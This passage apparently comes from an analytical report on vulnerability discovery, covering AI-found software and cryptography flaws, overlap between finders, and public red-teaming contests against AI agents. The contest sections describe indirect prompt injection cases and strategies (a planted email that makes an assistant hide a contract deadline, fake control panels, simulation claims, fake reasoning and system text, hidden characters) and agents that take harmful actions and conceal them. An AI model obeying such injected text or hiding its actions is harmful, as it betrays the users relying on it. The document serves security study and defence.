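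One of Anthropic's internal tests gives some evidence that the model itself was better. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to programs from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while the two older models caused at most about 275 each. Each model had the same number of runs, but a run of Mythos Preview may have cost more. Also, a crash isn't always a vulnerability.

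To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget, researchers would need two figures that the field records lack. One is the number of flaws that a search missed, which DARPA knew only for the flaws it had planted. Without that number, researchers can't calculate success rates from the single flaw found in curl or the 271 found in Firefox.

The other is the total effort, including the runs that found nothing and the hours people spent setting up searches and checking results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that a lot may depend on how well people direct the models and validate the models' findings. The Glasswing totals don't include those hours, so nobody can calculate from them how much effort each confirmed flaw took.

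### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

Garrity also collected 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, including one from Glasswing. The figure for all vulnerabilities in the same half-year was 1.4%. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

It was early to judge, because evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw is published, and CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the largest AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May. The two percentages also measure different things. Garrity got 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including those published earlier, by the number of flaws published in the period. The AI-found flaws were probably mostly recent, so attackers had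 had less time to use them, and they could be riskier even if the percentages were equal.

Google's analysts found in September that 50% of the vulnerabilities they considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for anything worse, so the difference is between low and medium risk. Google attributed much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at critical systems.

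The number of vulnerabilities published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but this increase doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities AI found. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) explains that organisations were also clearing backlogs and cataloguing more software. But Google says public data undercount AI discoveries, because finders don't always mention the tool they used.

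Discovery by defenders can help attackers. Mascellino reports that an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a way to run commands on BeyondTrust's remote-access products without logging in. Within four days of the flaw's announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. The flaw was a command injection, which is an old class of vulnerability, and customers had very little time to patch it.

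### A criminal zero-day

VulnCheck's figures mostly cover flaws that researchers found with AI and then published, but attackers who search with AI don't publish what they find. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had probably used AI to find a flaw in a popular tool for administering computers. Their script used the flaw to get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The tool's maker did not know about the flaw, and the criminals planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google warned the maker, and this warning may have stopped the attack in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them too.

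Google had high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked a model for the code.

The flaw came from an exception in which the developer had hard-coded a trust assumption. Misplaced trust is an old cause of flaws, so this was a new instance of a known class. The program ran exactly as written, so a fuzzer watching for crashes would have missed the flaw. To find it, the searcher had to understand what the second check was for and see that the exception defeated it. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers the best language models good at this, although they still struggle with the complicated permission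 rules of large companies. A searcher would need the same skill to recognize a new class of flaw that causes no crash.

This is consistent with VulnCheck's result. AI-found flaws that defenders publish may be no more likely than others to be exploited, even though criminals also use AI to find flaws of their own. One intercepted case doesn't show how often that happens, but Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thinks there are probably many more.

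### The PHP flaws

*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found two critical flaws, partly with an OpenAI model, in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password. On 21 October 2026, governments from the United States to Japan told website owners to patch PHP or consider taking their sites down. Some services at Wikipedia and 4chan went offline until their operators had installed the fix. Five days after the warning, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

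Both flaws had existed for decades in code that anyone could read. Showing that an attacker could use them took a very complex chain of steps, according to the security company Wiz. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the newest models had improved most at exploiting flaws. Defenders often put off fixing flaws that seem too awkward to use, and the PHP case suggests this is becoming less safe.

Sabin describes the age and effects of the flaws but not their causes, so we can't tell from the report whether either flaw belongs to a new class. The flaws caused alarm because they were severe and affected many websites, and they would have been just as urgent if they were new instances of an old mistake.

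### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptographers come to trust an algorithm after experts have tried for years to break it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses that this scrutiny had missed in cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and are as old as the methods. Even a perfect implementation of an affected algorithm would have them, so neither fuzzing nor a search for programming mistakes would reveal them.

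The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the weaknesses were the reason for a warning that the National Security Agency had issued days earlier. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

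The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The public can't tell whether it is a faster version of a known attack or the first of its kind, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name any algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours and that the AES result sped up an existing line of attack, which would make it a new technique within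 a known class.

Cryptography has better oracles than most software. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly. With oracles like these, a model can search for attacks that no one has described and get a clear answer about whether it has found one.

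## How far different finders overlap

Fixing a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Defenders can't see which flaws attackers have found, so researchers instead measure how often two finders discover the same flaw. The finders may be two testing tools, two bounty hunters, or a secretive company and the public.

The flaws that two groups have both found can be a small share of one group's list and a large share of the other's. Suppose the email agent's defenders have found 1,000 flaws, attackers have found 20, and 5 are on both lists. The attackers know 0.5% of the defenders' flaws, and the defenders know 25% of the attackers' flaws. The first figure affects how urgently the defenders need to fix a flaw they have just found. The second shows how many of the attackers' flaws the defenders' testing can remove.

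If defenders find most of the flaws that attackers find, more testing of the same kind helps a lot, and leaving a known flaw unfixed is dangerous because someone else will probably find it soon. If defenders find only a few of them, attackers can exploit the rest for years. Defenders then gain more from using a different kind of finder, or from limiting the damage an attack can do, than from repeating the same search. Low overlap also suggests that many flaws remain, since two people searching a small set would keep finding the same ones.

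### Four ways of testing one medical-records system

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical-records program with nearly four million lines of code. In systematic manual testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases, mostly from an OWASP checklist, and two people ran each one. In exploratory manual testing, 62 students on a security course each spent three hours attacking the program however they liked. Two dynamic tools sent malformed requests to the running program, and two static tools scanned its source code for suspicious patterns.

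| | Systematic manual | Exploratory manual | Dynamic tools | Static tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
| Flaws no other technique found | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| Injection | 5 | 119 | 11 | 58 |
| Broken access control | 2 | 15 | 1 | 261 |
| Login and identity failures | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Insecure design | 7 | 26 | 2 | 36 |
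| Logging and monitoring failures | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average flaws per hour (students) | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

The table leaves out some smaller types and 436 static-tool findings that fit none of OWASP's categories. Injection includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

The four techniques found 1,033 different flaws, and only one technique found each of 97% of them, mostly because the static tools shared just one flaw with the other three techniques. Those three, which all attack the running program, overlapped more, with at least two techniques finding 30 (14%) of their 211 flaws. Systematic testing added the fewest flaws, since other techniques also found 26 of its 37.

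Two tools of the same type can differ just as much. The two static tools shared only 10 findings. One found all 58 injection flaws in the static column, and the other found none.

How much the lists overlap also depends on how people count flaws. The static tools reported 233 flaws related to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. Most were functions that didn't specify which kinds of request they accepted. A dynamic tool reported the program's lack of protection against this attack as one flaw. If the 233 static findings also counted as one flaw, the static total would fall from 823 to 591.

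### Flaws per hour

Exploratory testing was significantly faster than the other techniques, but the students did it last. Elder (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, notes that several thought it helped that they knew the program and more about security by then. The exploratory rate of 2.22 flaws per hour is an average over separate teams, which often found the same flaws. Together, the 62 students spent about 186 hours and found 185 different flaws that the researchers could confirm, or about one per hour. A company that hires a crowd should expect a rate closer to one per hour.

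The dynamic tools were slow partly because of false alarms. One tool produced 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false, nearly all from a single rule about path traversal. Skill also affected speed. With the static tools, the students found 1.17 flaws per hour, while the researchers estimated their own rate at 18 to 32.

An earlier study, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013), tested the same four techniques on three smaller medical-records systems and ranked them in almost the reverse order.

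| System | Systematic manual | Exploratory manual | Dynamic tool | Static tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 0.55 | 0.40 | 71.00 | 32.40 |
| Tolven | 0.94 | 0.00 | 22.00 | 2.78 |
| PatientOS | 0.55 | 0.07 | Not tested | 11.15 |
| OpenMRS (Elder and colleagues) | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured. Austin and colleagues counted the time they spent reviewing possible flaws but not the time setting up the tools. They also seem to have counted nearly every correct alert as a separate flaw. In the later study, 787 correct alerts from the dynamic tools corresponded to just 23 flaws. The zero for Tolven comes from one person working for 15 hours.

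The ranking of techniques can change even on the same program. Metro (2020), in *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, tested OpenMRS with every technique except exploratory testing and found the most flaws per hour with dynamic tools, which came last in the 2022 study. The rankings are therefore a weak guide for choosing a technique. In all three studies, however, different techniques found largely separate sets of flaws.

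These separate sets still consist of known kinds of flaw. The researchers gave each finding a CWE type, and the tools followed rules for recognized weaknesses. Checklists also influenced which flaws testers found. In the earlier study, 42% of the systematic test cases were about logging, as were 99 of the 136 flaws that systematic testing found. In the later study, 4% of the test cases were about logging, and they led to three logging flaws.

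### Bug bounties

A bug bounty attracts many hunters with different habits. In 2017 Thomas Maillart and colleagues used records from the bounty platform HackerOne to model how the number of hunters affects the search. In their model, each further flaw in a product is harder for the same hunter to find, so the hunter's returns fall unless the rewards rise. A newcomer has different skills and has not yet reached the harder finds, so a programme can keep uncovering flaws after its first hunters stop finding them.

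Suppose, as a simplification, that after each find a hunter has a 50% chance of finding another flaw before giving up. The average number of further finds is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one. Keeping that hunter for years yields one more flaw on average, while ten newcomers who each find at least one could find twenty in total, minus any duplicates. Maillart and colleagues also found that hunters tend to move to newly opened programmes, where easy flaws remain. An old programme may therefore receive fewer reports because its hunters have left rather than because the product is safe.

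Different bug hunters fairly often report the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) quotes figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd, which rates flaws on five levels of severity. At the most severe level, 16.9% of flaws were reported by more than one hunter, compared with 28.1% at the second level and 25.8% at the third. The most serious flaws may be harder to find, which would explain why a smaller share of them had duplicate reports.

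Bounty records reflect the programmes' rules. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so some hunters avoid crowded areas, which lowers overlap, while others race to run the same tools on every new release, which raises it. Companies also pay only for what they recognize as a flaw, so reports of new classes of flaw may go unpaid. A company that shared Microsoft's initial view that SQL injection was not a problem would have paid nothing for it.

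### Flaws reported twice

Herr and colleagues went through the records of four widely used products to measure rediscovery, which is when two independent parties find the same flaw. They kept only high and critical flaws, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Product | Period | Flaws | Reported by at least two parties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
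| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Most rediscovered flaws had only one duplicate report, but one flaw had eleven.

The rates probably underestimate how often two people find the same flaw. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count effectively stops, which for some open-source projects may be only a week after the first report. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one, so this rediscovery is missing from the data. Android's high rate could partly reflect slower repairs, which leave more time for a second report.

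Other errors push the rate up. The paper's first version put it at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier explained in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, and others from one person reporting the same flaw several times. The corrected figures in the table still include cases where Google's fuzzers and an outsider found the same flaw, which is reasonable because attackers can run fuzzers too.

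### A private stock of zero-days

People who report flaws may be a poor guide to people who keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of zero-days for their 2017 RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The collection contained details of over 200 zero-days, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The flaws dated from 2002 to 2016 and stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

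CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stock of flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Herr and colleagues found much faster rediscovery. A second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws within a month.

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in popular products that many people were searching at the time, while Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep. A flaw that outsiders will soon find is worth little to such a group, so its collection probably contains more flaws that are hard to find. This difference in selection would make the rates differ even if every finder searched equally well.

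Neither study could detect a second finder who kept quiet. If two spy agencies held the same flaw for ten years, Ablon and Bogart would have counted no rediscovery until the flaw became public. The 5.7% figure therefore probably underestimates how often anyone else finds a secret flaw.

The rate is more useful as an estimate of how quickly public work removes flaws from an attacker's stock, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. In the first year, testing by everyone outside the group exposed about one in 18 of the group's flaws. But this was one collection, and other attackers may hold flaws that are easier to find. Criminals who need a flaw that works today have less reason to be choosy than a government supplier.

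Herr and colleagues mention a small check on a real attacker's stock of flaws. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the five serious flaws in the leak had already been found in use elsewhere and fixed. That is 20%, but five flaws are far too few for a reliable rate, and nobody knows what share of the agency's stock leaked. Herr and Schneier withdrew their attempt to apply their rates to the NSA, because outsiders don't know which flaws interest such an agency.

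All these figures date from before AI models searched software on a large scale. Herr and colleagues argue that when a tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to have it too, so attackers and defenders will tend to find the same flaws. They were writing about fuzzers, but the argument also applies to a few language models that everyone uses. However, the models also make it possible to find many more flaws, which gives searchers more chance of finding different ones. The two AI companies that announced weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 found theirs separately, but the public can't tell whether they found the same ones.

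### The zero-days that attackers use

Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days, also reviewed the ones that investigators had caught attackers using. It counted 58 for 2021, and Maddie Stone, who wrote the review, judged that only two stood out as novel. About two-thirds were memory errors, the kind of flaw that fuzzers and sanitizers were built to find.

The two are better described as new techniques, since neither was clearly a new class. One was an attack on iPhones through a message that the owner didn't have to open. The flaw was an integer overflow, and the novelty lay in the exploit, which built a working miniature computer out of the steps for decompressing an image. The other stood out because the attackers escaped the phone's sandbox, which is meant to confine a compromised program, using only logic errors and no memory corruption.

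Project Zero counted 41 zero-days that attackers used in 2022, and 17 of them were variants of flaws already reported. Some vendors had blocked only the particular attack they were shown and left the underlying mistake in place. Google counted 97 zero-days in 2023 and 75 in 2024. Common causes in 2024 included use-after-free, command injection and cross-site scripting, all long-known types of flaw.

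So the attackers who were caught mostly used new examples of known kinds of flaw. Defenders missed these flaws but wouldn't have needed a new idea to find them. Checking for variants of every reported flaw would have removed a good part of the 2022 list.

But these reviews cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Investigators look for signs they know, such as a program that crashes or code running where it shouldn't. An attack that has an unfamiliar cause is more likely to look like normal activity, such as an email agent forwarding a contract. Novel zero-days therefore probably make up a larger share of the zero-days in use than of those in the reviews, and there is no good way to tell how much larger.

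### Flaws that people reported without recognizing

Overlap studies assume that finders know what they have found. In *Estimating Software Vulnerabilities*, Wright, Larsen and McQueen (2013) looked for security flaws that users of the database program MySQL had reported as ordinary bugs. The versions they studied had 76 publicly known vulnerabilities and 30,728 public bug reports, far more reports than a small team could investigate.

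The researchers first scored each report on its wording. The word "exploit" added 120 points, for example, and "corruption" added 100. They then examined a sample from each range of scores, reproducing the bugs where they could and reading the code. They left out bugs that could only crash the server and bugs that attackers were unlikely to be able to exploit.

| Score | Reports | Examined | Vulnerabilities found | Implied total |
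|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 26,476 | 160 | 1 | 165 |
| 1 to 100 | 2,614 | 46 | 4 | 227 |
| 101 to 400 | 1,628 | 55 | 5 | 148 |
| Over 400 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Wright and colleagues found 12 unrecognized vulnerabilities in 271 reports. Scaling up each range gives an estimated total of about 543, with a 95% confidence interval of 499 to 587. That would be around seven times the number of publicly known vulnerabilities.

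The interval of 499 to 587 is much too narrow. It was calculated as if the rate in each sample were exactly right for the whole range. But the implied 165 vulnerabilities in the lowest range come from finding just one in 160 reports, and an ordinary 95% interval for that range alone runs from about 4 to 900. The estimate also depends heavily on the judgement of one researcher, with occasional help from another. Neither was an expert on databases, so they may well have missed some vulnerabilities. The 12 they found are still solid evidence that the public count was too low.

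Among about 1.5 million MySQL servers visible on the internet, the researchers found that the most widespread of the 12 flaws affected 413,065 and the least widespread 17,790. The maker had to recognize every flaw, because attackers could read the same bug reports and needed only one good one.

A maker today could have a language model read every report, which would remove the main limit on the 2013 study. The maker would still have to decide what counts as a security flaw. Its list of ordinary bugs may contain the first examples of the next class of vulnerability, as the crashes in the 1989 fuzzing study included a format string flaw. A model that looks only for known kinds of vulnerability would probably miss them.

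## Public competitions against AI systems

Different people tend to find different flaws, so a company that wants to know what its own testers have missed can invite hundreds or thousands of strangers to attack its AI systems in a public competition. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a fixed set of test attacks soon goes out of date because attackers adapt to each new defence. Public competitions help with this problem because each one brings in new attacks.

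### Scenarios, judges and anonymous models

In one scenario from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. The entrant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. This text must make the assistant mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers choose the user's task, where the entrant's text goes and the harm it must do, so the entrant controls only the text itself.

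In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), most scenarios used a program to check whether the agent took the harmful action and a language model to score the agent's reply from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. The judging model never saw the entrant's text, which made it harder for an attack to fool the judge as well as the agent.

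An attack counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but told the user about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and did so without telling the user in about half of those, so the published success rate for attacks against it is 8.5%. A company that worries about the harm itself should use the 16% figure.

The organisers gave each model a different random name for each entrant, so that nobody would choose a target by its reputation. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models.

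Organisers also decide how much entrants know. In the Arena, entrants saw the whole conversation up to the attack, the exact action they had to cause and the agent's reply. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Microsoft told entrants far less in its contest against an assistant much like the email agent. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), entrants couldn't see the assistant's output or the exact name of the tool that sent mail, but they still succeeded. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) quotes a winner who would have liked to read the replies, since a real attacker would test on their own account first.

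Giving entrants more information makes the results less realistic, but it lets them spend their time attacking instead of guessing names. That is a good trade-off if the aim is to find weaknesses rather than estimate how often real attacks succeed.

### From HackAPrompt to agents

In 2023 Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran HackAPrompt, in which about 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts against three language models. In most levels, entrants had to make the model print one exact phrase and nothing else. The organisers sorted the attacks into 29 techniques and thought one of them was new. ChatGPT kept adding words after the phrase, so entrants using the new technique padded their prompts until the model had room for little more than the phrase. This was a real discovery, but entrants needed it only because the contest allowed no extra words.

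By 2025 the competitions were targeting AI agents. Gray Swan's agent challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April that year, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 succeeded. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a policy it was supposed to follow, for instance by showing one patient's medical records to another patient. Entrants got every model to break a policy at least once in every scenario.

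The totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%. It divides successes by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain several attempts. On this measure, indirect attacks had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Someone who had collected these attacks could therefore have used them on a new model without devising new ones.

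### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The contest in late 2025 was smaller and covered only indirect attacks. It lasted three weeks and had a $40,000 prize pool. The agent used tools such as email or a shopping site in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. OpenAI later tried *GPT-Red* (2026), a language model it had trained to attack other models, on the same scenarios.

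Entrants submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts included those that entrants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the agent's reply.

Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of scenarios that entrants broke at least once, excluding four pilot scenarios. Entrants broke all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for Opus 4.5. The low average for Opus therefore hides large differences between scenarios. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that all 324 failed would be 0.995^324, or about 20%, and around 7 scenarios would have remained unbroken. In fact 24 remained unbroken, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others or received much less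 attention.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because entrants knew so much. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off the filters they normally put around their models. But the rates depend on who entered. A more skilled attacker could succeed more often, and an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success.

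### Successes kept pace with attempts

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without levelling off. In fuzzing, by contrast, Böhme and Falk found that each further batch of flaws took twice as many machines, but they counted distinct flaws rather than successful attacks.

Reusing one good template can keep such a line straight for a long time. The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if it used exactly the same text against the same model in the same scenario, so changing one word made it a new attack. The second main wave of the contest also added new scenarios, in which entrants could try old templates again. Several curves became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants were reusing a strategy that worked. Entrants kept succeeding throughout the three weeks, but the line would have looked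 much the same if they had stopped finding new techniques in the first week.

### Attacks that worked on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken.

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks rerun | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
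|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that worked on the most robust model usually worked on the others, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The agent challenge earlier in 2025 had shown a similar pattern. So a company that collects attacks by testing a cheap, weak model will learn little about a well-defended one. An attack that succeeds against a robust model is more useful, because it probably affects several companies' products.

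Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise if all the attacks were of the same kind and differed only in strength, because an attack strong enough to work on a robust model would work on less robust ones too. The 44 attacks on Opus came from the minority of scenarios where it had failed, and every model may have been weak in those. Entrants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would raise these figures.

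In the first row's contest, an attack often failed when the researchers ran it again on the model it had already broken. The organisers judged each attack on one run, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck. In another of its 2025 contests, Gray Swan required an attack to work in several test cases.

### Four people and their templates

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in a new scenario. To find them, the researchers converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks whose numbers were very similar, and kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks shared a template that included a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation.

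One person supplied all the attacks in that group. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups, ranked by number of scenarios covered, and nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that a few individuals matter a great deal, but the method makes that result more likely because it groups attacks by similar text, and people tend to reuse their own wording. If two entrants had the same idea but wrote it up very differently, the researchers would have put their attacks in separate groups.

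The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 with the most successes had about 88% of all successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but made far more attempts.

An organiser can't easily pick the best performers in advance. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A large crowd may be useful mainly because it is more likely to include a few top performers.

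### From a thousand clusters to 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues also counted the different strategies entrants had used. A language model labeled each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 short descriptions. A standard clustering program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a language model named and summarized each cluster from ten randomly chosen descriptions. Another model condensed the summaries into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand before settling on 27 strategies.

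Both numbers reflect choices made in the analysis. K-means, the clustering method, divides data into as many groups as the user specifies. The final 27 depended on what the last model and the researchers counted as different enough. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the number as 25.

Other people could reasonably have grouped the 27 strategies differently. The list has separate entries for fake system instructions, fake conversation history, fake tool results and fake formatting marks. These could be one strategy, because all four make the attacker's text look as if it came from a more trusted part of the conversation. A single entry covers encoded text, invisible characters and text hidden by a web page's styling, which could be three. Under a stricter test that groups strategies by shared cause, all 27 are techniques within one known class, indirect prompt injection.

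Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes the same problem in AgentBeats, a 2026 contest whose organisers clustered 1,433 winning attacks. One attack got an expenses agent to accept a fake executive approval, and another made a supply agent order fifty times too much stock. Lambda considered these the same technique in different vocabulary, although they would count as two if attacks were sorted by industry.

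The procedure is also likely to miss the rarest ideas. If an average cluster of 150 descriptions contains two that describe something nobody has seen before, a random sample of ten has only about a 13% chance of including at least one of them, and the summary might still leave it out. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to describe common attacks, but anyone looking for a new class would have to read the descriptions that fit their clusters badly.

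The strategies are hard to rank by success rate. The most successful one, which plants fake reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own, succeeded in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, and 24 of the 27 strategies had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The average attempt also used four strategies at once, so it is hard to tell which of them made an attempt succeed.

### What the scenarios leave out

Entrants can't find an attack surface that the organisers didn't include. In the Arena, the attacker controlled one marked place in one document, email or web page, and the agent had one turn to respond. This excluded attacks that build up over several exchanges or combine text from two sources. Tenable's researchers found the flaw in ChatGPT's browsing by studying how the parts of the product fitted together, which an Arena entrant would have had no reason to do.

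The organisers also specified the harm in advance. If an entrant had made the email assistant do something much worse than hiding a deadline, the program that checked for the target action would have recorded a failure. Checking only for a set action makes judging fast and consistent, but it discards the unexpected results that a search for unknown attacks is meant to find. The organisers could keep some of these cases by having someone review runs where the agent did something that the user hadn't requested and the scenario didn't require.

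The mix of scenarios also affects which model looks safest. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Attacks succeeded least often in coding, perhaps because the organisers built those scenarios from records of real work, whereas language models simulated parts of the others. If realistic scenarios are harder to attack, contests that use simulated ones overstate the danger, at least for the attacks they include.

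An attack surface that nobody tests may be far weaker than the ones researchers test. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 multi-step attacks on web-browsing agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. None succeeded. When the same models worked as coding agents, attacks placed in skills, which are add-on instructions for an agent, succeeded in up to 100% of cases. Saban concludes that companies have hardened their models mostly on the browser surface, which researchers attack most. Gray Swan shares its contest data with the companies whose models it tests, so its choice of scenarios may also influence what those companies fix.

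Organisers can focus a competition on neglected areas. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, built its 2026 challenge around the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific. Few people in the Arena explored languages other than English, which the strategy list records in only 1,550 attacks.

### Paying for success or for novelty

Most of the prize money in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge was for successful attacks, which did not have to be meaningfully distinct, although the company tells potential customers in *Test Safety at Scale* that participants are "incentivized to find what's novel". Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists three prizes that made up 91% of the $171,800 pool: $86,000 for the entrants who broke the most combinations of model and scenario, $45,000 to be divided among all successes, and $25,800 for the first person to break every scenario of a weekly wave on a given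 model. Another $5,000 went to newcomers. Only the remaining $10,000, for harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused, required entries to be meaningfully distinct.

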